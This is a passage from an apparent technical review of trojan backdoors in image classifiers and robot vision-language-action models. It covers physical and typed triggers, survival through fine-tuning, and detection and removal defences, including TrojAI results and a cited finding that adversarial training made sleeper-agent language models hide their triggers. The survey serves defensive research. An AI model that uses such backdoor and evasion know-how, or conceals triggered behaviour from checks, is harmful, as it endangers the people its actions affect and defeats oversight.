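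The paper describes the real-world results as lower than the simulated ones. For $\pi_0$-fast, this is true only of TabVLA, whose rate fell from 94% to 20%. The simulated trigger was a red dot inserted into the image and the real one was a cube on a table, so the drop could come from the new trigger, the camera or the robot. The other two rates were higher on the real arm, one slightly and the other considerably, although the tasks differed from those in simulation.

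### The object or the word?

BackdoorVLA's trigger is only partly physical. The cube reaches the model through the camera, but the word must appear in the user's instruction. In simulation, Li and colleagues trained separate trojans triggered by the object alone, the word alone, and both together. The table shows how often the robot carried out the attacker's sequence.

| Trigger | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | $\pi_0$-fast |
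|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 50.4% | 46.8% | 41.5% |
| Word only | 86.4% | 58.7% | 55.0% |
| Both | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The word alone worked better than the object alone on all three models, and adding the object to the word made the attack less effective. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA followed the attacker's sequence 100% of the time with the word alone and 5.3% with the object alone. The reported real-arm results for BackdoorVLA use only the combined trigger, so the 50% success rate doesn't show that a cube alone can make a robot do a chosen task.

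Huang and colleagues' blue-cup experiment is better evidence for that. They used a different arm and model ($\pi_{0.5}$) and added a blue cup to the scene without changing the instructions. For each of four tasks, the training data contained 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones.

| Instructed task | Clean success, untampered | Clean success, trojaned | Trojaned, cup present: attacker's task done | Trojaned, cup present: instructed task failed |
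|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bowl onto white plate | 75% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Toy apple into blue bowl | 70% | 70% | 40% | 100% |
| Yellow cup into blue tray | 70% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Apple into bowl, then to tray | 35% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| All | 62.5% | 60% | 57.5% | 90% |

The robot put the cup on the white plate in 46 of 80 trials. It failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials (90%), but it also failed in 32 of 80 (40%) when there was no cup, so the trigger accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 90% failure rate.

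The real-robot results don't include a test of an untampered model with the blue cup in view. This matters most for the first task, since a robot told to put a blue bowl on a white plate might sometimes pick up a blue cup by mistake. The last task, where the attack did best, is harder to explain this way. Each percentage in the four task rows comes from only 20 trials, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack is feasible but not uniformly reliable.

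Li and colleagues argue that trojans suit this kind of attack better than adversarial examples because training can teach the model a new sequence of actions, though an untampered robot can already do many things an attacker might want. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) computed a printed pattern, which could be disguised as a tablecloth, to make a robot hand somebody a knife instead of an apple. They attacked models that produce an intermediate plan before moving. When they gave one such model, GraspVLA, the plan for one task and the instruction for another, it completed the planned task 94.2% of the time and never completed the instructed one. A second model, MolmoAct, completed the planned task 12.9% of the time and the instructed task 16.3% of the time, so controlling the plan doesn't always give control of the robot.

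### An open drawer or a white bag

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used triggers that people would expect to see, whereas a stray cube or cup might look out of place. Some triggers depend on the state of an object, such as an open drawer or a cup with its lid on. Others are in the background, such as a white bag or a person in a plaid shirt.

The trojan attack on $\pi_0$ has two versions. One locks the arm in a fixed pose. The other slightly shifts the early part of the process that turns random numbers into a movement, so the arm moves smoothly but misses the object. The table gives simulation results for the second version. An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task for any reason.

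| LIBERO task group | Failed without trigger | Failed with object-state trigger | Failed with background trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (long tasks) | 17–18% | 64.4% | 88.9% |
| Goal | 2–5% | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 1–4% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| Spatial | 3–4% | 91.1% | 100% |

The trigger clearly causes most of these failures, unlike the printed pattern on the Franka arm. In another simulated test, the trigger was an upside-down cup. The attack succeeded at least 95% of the time when the researchers halved or doubled the cup's size or moved it. When the cup was upright or on its side, the robot's failure rate stayed near 10%, so the model had learned to respond to the cup's orientation, not just its presence.

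For the real-robot test, An and colleagues used a Franka arm with two cameras and recorded ten demonstrations of each of ten tasks, five at a desk and five in a kitchen. They report that the trojaned models did well on ordinary tasks but "consistently fail when the trigger is present". However, they give no success rates or number of trials for the real arm. The evidence is two illustrated cases. With a white bag in the background, the arm stopped short of an ink bottle it was meant to pick up, and with a lid on a nearby cup, the gripper closed on empty air beside a bowl. Like the photograph of the Post-it note, these cases fall well short of the standard for physical tests set out earlier.

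Triggers this ordinary would also appear by accident. A robot that misses its target whenever a drawer is open would fail often in a real kitchen. The owner might not suspect a trojan, though, because a missed grasp looks like a normal error.

An and colleagues chose visual triggers partly because they thought verbal ones would work badly. They had found that an untampered $\pi_0$ ignored extra words in its instruction and still put the bowl on the plate when they deleted the word "bowl". This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, which came from trojaned models that, unlike an untampered model, had learned to respond to a meaningless extra word.

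### A real robot with a typed trigger

The best success rates on a physical robot come from an attack triggered by text. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to harmless-looking phrases at the start of an instruction, such as "Based on the task description". Because the trigger did not pass through a camera, the results provide no evidence about the effects of lighting, distance or viewing angle.

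Each phrase produced a particular kind of failure. The gripper closed too early, grasped in the wrong place, opened too early or let go in the wrong place. The attacker also chose an offset $\Delta$ from the target. If $d$ is the gripper's actual offset when it first closes or opens, the attack succeeded only if

$$\lVert d-\Delta\rVert_1<\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a small tolerance. This is much stricter than counting any failure. On two tasks, picking up and placing an eggplant and a cup, the robot failed in the chosen way in 93% to 100% of trials, with 30 trials in each condition. Without a trigger phrase, it completed 93% of the eggplant tasks and all of the cup tasks.

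Liu and colleagues tested visual triggers only in simulation, using a simpler form of poisoning. In one group of tasks, the visual trigger produced the misplaced grasp in 99.8% of runs but never made the gripper close early. The high rates for typed phrases may therefore not apply to objects in the scene.

The trojan in *State Backdoor* (2026) is harder to classify because its trigger is the robot arm's starting pose. The pose is physical, but the model receives it as joint positions, and nothing in the camera's view has to change.

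Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, trained trojans that one added word activates and another suppresses. Two of their three designs succeeded on 63% to 71% of recorded test frames. The paper also includes photographs of a small robot arm that swerves and fails to grasp a piece of rubbish, then works normally after the suppressing word is added. These photographs only illustrate what the trojan is meant to do. The researchers scripted the movements by hand and state that no trained trojaned model was controlling the arm. They leave the physical test for future work.

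### After the user retrains the model

Users often download a general robot model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on demonstrations of their own tasks. Gu and colleagues' road-sign trojan survived a similar step but no longer produced a chosen label. Trojans in robot models also survive fine-tuning to varying degrees. The table shows simulated results before and after fine-tuning on clean demonstrations.

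| Trojan | What counted as success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues, Goal tasks | Any failed task | 100% | 67.7% (10,000 steps) |
| An and colleagues, Spatial tasks | Any failed task | 73.3% | 55.6% (10,000 steps) |
| Huang and colleagues, blue-cup study | Attacker's task completed | 86.4% | 73.4% (5,000 steps) |

The last row is the most worrying because the robot still completed the attacker's whole task nearly three-quarters of the time. Clean success also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so the robot may have become a little worse at everything. The fine-tuning in these tests used the same kinds of task as the original training.

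Zhou and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker tampers with the model before release and the user fine-tunes it for different tasks. Their trojan is meant only to make the robot fail when a certain object is present. They report an average attack success rate of 95.3% after fine-tuning OpenVLA on clean simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for the older BadVLA method. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the rates were 85.9% and 45.2%.

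They then fine-tuned a trojaned model for a real Franka arm, with a blue mug as the trigger, and report a success rate of 79.8%. This figure isn't a share of trials. If $S$ is the trojaned model's task success rate and $C$ the untampered model's, the formula is

$$\Big(1-\frac{S_{\text{trigger}}}{C_{\text{trigger}}}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{no trigger}}}{C_{\text{no trigger}}}$$

with a maximum of 100%. It measures how much of the robot's normal ability the trigger destroys, with a penalty if the trojan also harms ordinary performance.

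| Real task | Untampered, no mug | Untampered, mug | Trojaned, no mug | Trojaned, mug | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 45% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

Zhou and colleagues also tested an untampered robot as a control, and the mug made almost no difference to it. The trojan therefore survived fine-tuning and still responded to a real object. But the trojaned robot was poor at these tasks even without the mug, succeeding 28.3% of the time on average. With the mug, it succeeded 5.3% of the time, a drop of 23 percentage points. In the box task, which has the highest reported rate, the trigger changed the outcome in only about one trial in six.

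## Finding trojans that use physical triggers

Fine-tuning weakened some of the robot trojans without removing them, so an owner who suspects a trojan has to look for it. Someone with the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Someone with only the finished model can examine its weights or try to work out what would trigger a wrong answer. Whoever runs the model can check each incoming image before acting on the model's output.

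Researchers designed the early detection methods for digital triggers, such as a coloured square in the corner of an image file. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues tested four of these methods on their trojaned face-recognition models, which used sunglasses, tattoos and other everyday objects as triggers, and all four methods did badly.

### Four defences against six objects

The group found seven published defences and chose four, prioritising those whose authors had released their code. It left out fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues had used on a road-sign detector, because the model's owner would need photographs that were certain to be clean.

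| Defence | Where it looks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Training data | Poisoned and clean images activate different neurons |
| Spectral Signatures | Training data | Poisoned images are statistical outliers inside the model |
| Neural Cleanse | Finished model | An unusually small change is enough to turn any image into the target |
| STRIP | Incoming image | The trigger still works with another picture blended over it |

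The tests used the six objects that had worked well as triggers, a poisoning rate of 25%, and each of the ten volunteers in turn as the target.

| Trigger | Activation Clustering: poisoned images found | Spectral Signatures: poisoned images found | Neural Cleanse: trojaned models flagged | STRIP: triggered inputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 43% | 44% | 60% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 47% | 41% | 10% | 41% |
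| Tattoo, outline | 54% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 48% | 44% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 42% | 45% | 0% | 39% |

### Searching the training photographs

Activation Clustering groups training images by the neurons they activate in the network's later layers. It can separate poisoned images from clean ones only if the trigger activates neurons that clean images don't. Gu and colleagues' road-sign detector had such neurons, but its trigger was a plain yellow square, which looks unlike most things that appear on a sign. Triggers that look more like ordinary parts of a sign may not activate separate neurons.

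Glasses and scarves are much less unusual to a network trained on photographs of faces. Wenger and colleagues think this is why clean and triggered photographs activated many of the same neurons. The method wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs and was more likely to flag a clean photograph than a poisoned one.

As evidence for the overlap, the group reports correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between neuron activations on clean photographs and on photographs with the objects. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to the table's caption, the figures come from a model with a sunglasses trojan. Tape or a tattoo would have had no special effect in that model, so high correlations for those objects would be unsurprising. The sunglasses had the lowest correlation in both measured layers, at 0.60 and 0.33. If the caption is right, the real trigger changed the model's internal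 activity quite a lot, and the clustering still failed to pick it out.

Spectral Signatures looks for outliers among training images that share a label. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, $\bar h$ is the average list for that label, and $v$ is the direction in which the lists vary most, each image gets the score

$$s_i=\big(v\cdot(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

The owner deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model. The method found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs but lowered the attack success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

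The deletions achieved so little partly because many poisoned photographs remained. The training data contained about 428 clean photographs and 143 poisoned ones. Deleting 43% of the poisoned ones leaves about 81, a poisoning rate of 16%, or more if the method also deletes clean photographs. The group had already found that a rate of 15% to 25% was enough for a successful attack.

The high poisoning rate may have hurt both methods in another way. Poisoned photographs labeled as the target outnumbered genuine ones by about three to one, so a search for outliers could easily have picked the clean ones. The methods may therefore have failed partly because so many of these photographs were poisoned, and not only because the triggers were real objects. Wenger and colleagues report results only for physical triggers. Testing a digital trigger at the same poisoning rate would have helped to separate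 the two explanations.

### Working backwards from the label

Neural Cleanse needs only the finished model and some clean images. For each label $y$, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets where the pattern goes, that together make the model give that label to every image in a set $X$:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta((1-m)\,x+m\Delta),\,y\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

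The last term keeps the mask small. The method is much like computing a universal perturbation, except that it aims to compare labels. A trojan gives the model a shortcut to one label, so the patch for that label should be much smaller than the patches for other labels. The method turns this difference into an anomaly score and flags any model that scores above 2.

*Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) tested Neural Cleanse on models that classified small pictures. The trojaned models responded to a digital trigger, a square two or three pixels wide. Neural Cleanse flagged 93 of 100 trojaned models and none of 50 clean ones. It flagged an average of 17% of the face models with physical triggers. Both tests used ten labels, so the number of labels cannot explain the difference.

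Variation may matter more than size in explaining why Neural Cleanse misses physical triggers. A real object's position, angle and lighting change from one photograph to the next, while Neural Cleanse searches for a single patch that works in every image. Because it looks for a small patch, it could also miss a bandana that covers much of the face, but it missed every model that used the tattoos, which were small.

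Another result from Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they used a digital trigger that changed with each picture, Neural Cleanse flagged none of 15 trojaned models, while their own method flagged all 15. Their method first computes a universal perturbation for each label and then shrinks it, whereas Neural Cleanse starts from a random pattern. In one example, the perturbation for the target label measured 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other labels. In a comparison on larger images, their method was also about four times as fast as Neural Cleanse.

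Xu and colleagues used only digital triggers, so it is unclear whether their method would find a trojan triggered by sunglasses. Even when a digital trigger varies between images, the attacker computes that variation, and it need not resemble how sunglasses change in appearance when the wearer turns their head.

### Blending the incoming picture

STRIP checks images while the model is in use. The owner blends the incoming picture with random clean ones and looks at how much the model's answer changes. A blended face is hard to recognise, so the model should name different people each time. If the picture contains a trigger strong enough to override the rest of the image, the model should keep giving the attacker's label.

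Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If $p_k(y)$ is the score for label $y$ on the $k$th of $N$ blends, the average entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{y}p_k(y)\log p_k(y)$$

STRIP blends a picture with others, and unusually little variation in the model's answers suggests a trigger. When Wenger and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean pictures would cause a false alarm, STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of pictures with a trigger. A bright digital square remains visible in a blend, but a tattoo or a pair of glasses fades into the second face, so the model gives a range of names, as it does for a clean picture.

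These rates would make STRIP hard to use in practice. If 1,000 people pass a camera and one of them is wearing the trigger, STRIP would raise about 50 false alarms and probably miss the attacker.

The method might be better at detecting trojans designed to work in difficult conditions. Xue and colleagues trained their trojan to respond to triggers that were dim, distant or at an angle, and a trigger that works in a poor photograph may also work in a blended image. Attackers who make a trojan more reliable could therefore also make it easier to detect.

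### Nineteen thousand test models

The TrojAI programme tested detection on a far larger scale. IARPA announced it in February 2019 and started it in 2020. According to the final report by Reese and colleagues, its original aim was to find trojans in finished models, because organisations often obtain models from outside without seeing the training data. A second phase began in 2022 and added trojan removal. Methods for finding poisoned training data were mostly outside the programme's scope.

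The programme ran as a series of competitive rounds, and the testers trained a new collection of models for each one. They produced 19,264 models in total, about half of them with trojans. Research teams received some of these models, labelled as clean or trojaned, and built detection software. NIST then ran the software on withheld models, with no internet connection. Later rounds provided fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one trojaned, which is closer to what a real inspector would have.

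The main measure became the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The two dominant approaches were trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, reconstructs a trigger from the model. Weight analysis calculates statistics of the model's weights, such as their average, spread and eigenvalues, and trains a second classifier on them to tell clean models from trojaned ones, without running the model on any input. The table gives the range of the best trigger-inversion scores across rounds, beside one team's weight-analysis scores from seven later rounds.

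| Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.86–0.93 | – |
| Object detection | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Text tasks | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agents trained by reward | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Malware and network traffic | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | – |

The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. Weight analysis often took less than 20 minutes for a whole round, but the object-detection round took 34 hours and gave one of the method's worst results. The method's accuracy tended to fall as models grew, probably because a large network can spread a trojan over many small changes.

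These scores are good, and much better than any in the face-recognition tests. But the detectors had practice models from the same round, and teams put a lot of work into adjusting their software to each round. Reese and colleagues also found that methods for one kind of AI often failed on another. A buyer with one unfamiliar model would have less information to work with.

### How close the tests came to real objects

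The programme's image triggers were digital. In the early rounds, the testers combined a street photograph with an artificial traffic sign and put a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, like a photo filter. The object-detection rounds included triggers that made a bounding box disappear, move or appear where there was no object. Some of these rounds started from real photographs.

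The testers made the triggers harder to find in ways that matter for physical ones. Some worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some had a texture. The pictures could also include artificial rain and fog. None of this reproduces the changes that occur when a camera photographs a physical trigger, so an AUC of 0.93 on road signs doesn't predict how well the same detector would find a trojan triggered by a Post-it note, let alone one triggered by sunglasses.

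Reese and colleagues acknowledge a closely related limit. Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, and it can work poorly when the trigger resembles something in ordinary data, as everyday accessories do.

The report comes closest to such triggers when it describes an entry in a 2024 competition, where the task was to show people what a trigger looked like. The organisers supplied one image classifier containing 16 trojans. Eight responded to an ordinary object in the picture, such as a fork or an apple, and the rest to a patch or an overall texture. The programme's researchers entered FEUD, which first computes a patch that produces the target label. A second model describes the patch in words, and an image generator then redraws it to look more natural.

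The organisers showed the results to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With FEUD, 88% recognised the sandwich, 85% the fork and 76% the doughnut, but only 3% the apple. Overall textures were much harder to recognise, at 5% to 27%.

So trigger inversion can sometimes reveal an everyday object, even when the trojan is unreliable (these four worked on only 31% to 43% of pictures). But the competitors knew in advance that the model had trojans and what the four triggers were. An inspector without this knowledge would have to repeat the search for every label and decide whether a picture of a fork was evidence of a trojan.

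Detectors in general may struggle with unreliable trojans. An attacker who can walk past a camera many times doesn't need a trigger that works every time. When the testers tried the programme's detectors on question-answering models with weaker trojans, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. Four detectors that had been perfect on language models with reliable trojans gave mixed results on 12 with weaker ones, and the worst did little better than guessing. These results come from text models, so they only suggest what might happen with images.

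Researchers have continued to work on finding physical triggers in particular. For example, Raj and colleagues (2025) took on much the same task that Neural Cleanse failed.

### Clean models that look trojaned

A detector also has to avoid flagging clean models as trojaned, which was a persistent difficulty for the programme. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. Some of these models may have had natural trojans, learned without an attacker.

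To compare these weaknesses with planted trojans, the testers computed small patches for a set of road-sign classifiers, matching the size and position of the planted triggers. On some trojaned models, they rediscovered the trigger by accident. In the other cases, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not undermine the programme's scores. That is reasonable for triggers this reliable, but a physical trigger that works 60% of the time would be harder to tell from a natural weakness.

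### Adversarial training and trojans

Adversarial training is a standard defence against adversarial examples. During training, an algorithm looks for the small change to each image that does the most damage, and the model learns to give the right label anyway:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{loss}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ sets how large the changes can be. Adversarial training uses the labels as given, so if the training data contains a photograph of someone in sunglasses labeled with the target's name, the model learns to keep giving that name when the picture changes slightly. Putting on sunglasses also changes the picture far more than a typical $\epsilon$ allows.

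Conversely, trojan detection does not protect against adversarial examples. A perfect trojan detector would have passed both of the road-sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues fooled with stickers, because nobody had tampered with either classifier. An owner worried about both attacks needs both kinds of defence.

The TrojAI testers used adversarial training so that detectors would be less likely to mistake an ordinary adversarial weakness for a trojan, but it may have had the opposite effect on some models. In one round of image classifiers and one of text models, the clean models that most detectors got wrong had usually received stronger adversarial training than the others. The testers also found a link between adversarial training and how well detectors did on trojaned models, and suspected that the training makes triggers harder to recover.

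This is a correlation, and it did not appear in every round. Many clean models with the same settings caused no trouble. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without adversarial training would be more convincing.

Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of language models in which adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This made the unwanted behaviour harder to see but did not remove it. It is an open question whether the same thing happens with image models and physical triggers.

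### Removing a trojan or keeping it out

Retraining has the most evidence behind it, with mixed results. It barely weakened the trojan in Liu and colleagues' road-sign detector, and deleting little-used neurons weakened it more. Retraining also failed to remove some of the robot trojans.

The TrojAI programme measured both sides of the trade-off with a score called fidelity. If $S$ is the attack success rate and $A$ is clean accuracy, then

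$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

A repair that removes the trojan but ruins the model therefore scores badly. The table shows results for road-sign classifiers in a 2024 round.

| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
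| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The last two methods come from one team, which trained a second network to compare an incoming image's activations with those of 300 clean reference images. The correction method worked very well here, but the team had 288 similar road-sign classifiers to learn from, half of them trojaned. In a related test, using reference images from a different kind of data raised attack success from 18% to 29%. The triggers were digital patches, so the table doesn't show whether the method could correct for a real object used as a trigger.

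Another team blurred the images to remove triggers, reasoning that triggers tend to contain fine detail. Blurring is unlikely to help against large accessories, since it had little effect on the sunglasses and bandana that Wenger and colleagues tested. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a trojan from a model as an unsolved problem and warn that a repaired model may still contain part of its trojan.

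The report recommends that organisations test models before any critical use, preferably with a dedicated team, and combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, input filtering and continuous monitoring. Using several safeguards is sound because each has failed somewhere, but the report doesn't measure how much protection checks on a model's origin provide.

In principle, checking a model's hash would expose a trojaned copy that somebody had swapped in for the original, but it can't show that the publisher was honest or that the training data was clean. Most of the downloadable models that Gu and colleagues examined didn't list a hash.

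Checking the training data by eye is more promising for physical triggers than the results for Activation Clustering suggest, because a person can spot a mislabeled face without knowing what the trigger is. But this would miss clean-label attacks such as the one by Dao and colleagues, and it is impractical for datasets of millions of web images.

Adding a second sensor, another common suggestion, offers little protection if both sensors feed one model trained on poisoned data. Chaturvedi and colleagues' reflective panel worked on a detector that combined LiDAR with a camera. Two separately trained models would be harder to attack. If a T-shirt hid a pedestrian from the camera's detector, an independent LiDAR detector could still detect the person. The LiDAR detector would help less with a misread road sign, because LiDAR measures shape well but is poor at reading print on a flat surface.

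## How trojan triggers and physical adversarial examples compare

An adversarial example most closely resembles a trojan trigger when a single computed pattern, called a universal perturbation, works on many inputs. A printed patch is one form of universal perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues computed a separate change for each photograph they made a network misclassify as an "ostrich". An attacker computes a universal perturbation once and can then add it to new pictures, much as Gu and colleagues' yellow square worked on road signs that were not in their detector's training data.

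### One pattern for many pictures

Write $k_\theta(x)$ for the label that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to picture $x$, and $x\oplus t$ for the same picture with pattern $t$ added. A targeted universal perturbation makes an untampered model give the attacker's label $y^*$ to nearly every picture:

$$\Pr_x\big[k_\theta(x\oplus t)=y^*\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number. A trojan trigger has to do this to a model with tampered weights $\theta^*$, and it should not do it to an untampered one. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, write the two conditions as

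$$\Pr_x\big[k_{\theta^*}(x\oplus t)=y^*\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big[k_{\theta}(x\oplus t)=y^*\big]\ \le\ \delta'$$

where $\delta'$ is also small. A clean-model control tests the second condition.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) argues that a trojan triggered by a pattern of pixels does the same job as an adversarial patch, which works on an untampered model, but demands more of the attacker, who has to change the model as well as the input. The paper calls this threat model "strictly inferior". A trojan is therefore worth the extra work only if it can do something that a universal perturbation can't, or do it more reliably.

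### A feature found or planted

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also explain why the two attacks look similar. Both add a feature to the input that the model treats as evidence for a class. The adversarial attacker analyses a finished model to find such a feature, while the trojan attacker plants one during training. In both cases, the model adds up the evidence and chooses the label with the highest score.

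Some of the best support for this view comes from Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, who measured what a planted trigger does inside a network. If $\varphi(x)$ is the list of activations in a late layer, they average it over clean pictures and over the same pictures with the trigger, and take the direction from one average to the other:

$$d=\frac{\bar\varphi_{\text{trig}}-\bar\varphi_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\bar\varphi_{\text{trig}}-\bar\varphi_{\text{clean}}\rVert_2}$$

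They then shifted the activations of 100 clean images along $d$, without changing the images themselves. With no shift, the average score for the attacker's label was about 7%. At 60% of the distance that the real trigger moves the activations, it was about 90%, and at the full distance it was close to 100%. In this network at least, the trigger works by adding one internal signal, and anything else that produced the same signal would have the same effect.

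Ordinary adversarial examples rarely produce errors that favor the attacker's label, even when the model contains a trojan. When Abad and colleagues computed untargeted changes against trojaned models, the models made many errors, but the attacker's label was among the least common wrong answers. An untargeted search finds the smallest change that produces any wrong label, and for most pictures that label isn't the attacker's. An owner therefore can't rule out a trojan just because adversarial errors show no preference for a particular label.

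### What planting allows

The planted-feature view explains what the attacks have in common, but there is still a good case for distinguishing them firmly. In their survey of trojan attacks, Gao and colleagues base the distinction on whether the attacker chooses the pattern. A trojan attacker can use any convenient pattern as the trigger, whereas a universal patch depends on the model, so the attacker has to accept whatever pattern the computation produces.

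That freedom matters in at least three ways. Triggers can be tiny. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a trojan with a single-pixel trigger in models trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Triggers can also be ordinary objects, such as the shop-bought glasses that Chen and colleagues used, whereas Sharif and colleagues had to print a computed pattern. And triggers can be made to work only under certain conditions, like the bull's-eye that caused people, but nothing else, to be labelled "teddy bear".

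Some trojans don't require the attacker to be present. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe "semantic" triggers that already occur in unmodified inputs, such as a car in a rare colour. The feature has to be uncommon, because a model that gives the wrong answer on a large share of normal inputs can't be accurate on its normal task. The umbrella trojan described earlier had this problem.

A trojan can also change which task a model performs. In one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments, a model that counted the faces in a photograph switched to identifying particular people when the trigger was present. They note that adversarial examples have also made models perform a different task, but with a perturbation that covered almost 90% of the image. The two kinds of attack differ less on robots, where both have produced an action the attacker chose.

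Gao and colleagues add that trojans usually have much higher success rates than universal patches, especially when the attacker wants a particular label. This is plausible because training can strengthen a model's response to a trigger, while a patch has to exploit a response the model already has. But this argument is weaker as a general rule than the one about free choice, because some untampered models are very easy to fool.

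### Triggers that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for triggers in 56 downloaded models with no known tampering. They found at least one "natural backdoor" in each of the 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse software. For one ImageNet classifier, they computed a patch about 22 pixels wide that covered 0.9% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger. The patch made the model give the chosen label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images.

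This result undercuts Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's claim that only trojans offer patterns that are both universal and small. A patch of nearly 500 pixels is much bigger than a single pixel, but it is small enough for most practical purposes.

The study's total of 315 natural backdoors is less informative, because it covers very different kinds of change. Replacing half of the picture with half of a picture from another class fooled 20 small-image classifiers 99.95% of the time on average, which Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. Patches are a fairer test. They fooled the same classifiers 88% of the time on average, ranging from 76% to 96%, although each figure is the highest among the five or six target labels tried. One kind of trigger that subtly warps the image averaged only 32%, so not every planted trigger has a natural counterpart.

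It is debatable whether natural patch backdoors need their own name. Tao and colleagues distinguish them from universal perturbations, which they define narrowly as imperceptible and having no particular target label. If universal perturbations include visible patches aimed at a chosen label, as they do in this report, a natural patch backdoor is one of them. Gao and colleagues had already suggested that a universal patch could be seen as a "ghost" backdoor, a property of a clean model that has the effect of a trojan.

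*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a paper on models that read computer code, instead reserves the term "natural backdoor" for features that occur in the training data and that the model has wrongly learned to associate with an answer. By that standard, the clearest example is in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023). Adding a tennis ball to an ordinary photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". The ball is an everyday object rather than a computed pattern, and nobody tampered with the model.

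Khaddaj and colleagues compare this with a trigger they planted themselves. They pasted hats onto some of the training pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Someone who saw only the training data would find some cats in hats and many tennis balls labelled "tennis ball", and nothing in the data would show that the hats were an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial".

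To make progress anyway, they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be how well a model does, on average, on examples with a certain feature when its training set contains $k$ other examples with it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A planted red square has high strength because the model can learn it from a few examples, whereas one more picture with some sky in it changes the model very little. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger anyway, so a defender has no reason to deal with the planted one first.

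This argument is convincing about what anyone can learn from the data alone, but it doesn't show that the distinction is artificial for someone who knows the model's history or can train another model. If the owner retrains without the attacker's hats, the model stops associating hats with cats, but the tennis ball still works. The two cases also call for different responses, since a planted trigger means somebody has had access to the data or the model.

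The source of the weakness also affects how many models share it. Tao and colleagues computed triggers jointly on three classifiers of small images and tested them on five others trained on the same images. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the dataset is largely responsible. An attacker could therefore compute a natural trigger without the victim's exact model if they had models trained on similar data.

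It is less certain how common such strong weaknesses are. In the TrojAI road-sign models, natural patches were never as reliable as the planted triggers. Tao and colleagues also tested their patches only digitally, and a patch that works on 94% of image files may do much worse when printed and photographed.

### Testing the trigger on a clean model

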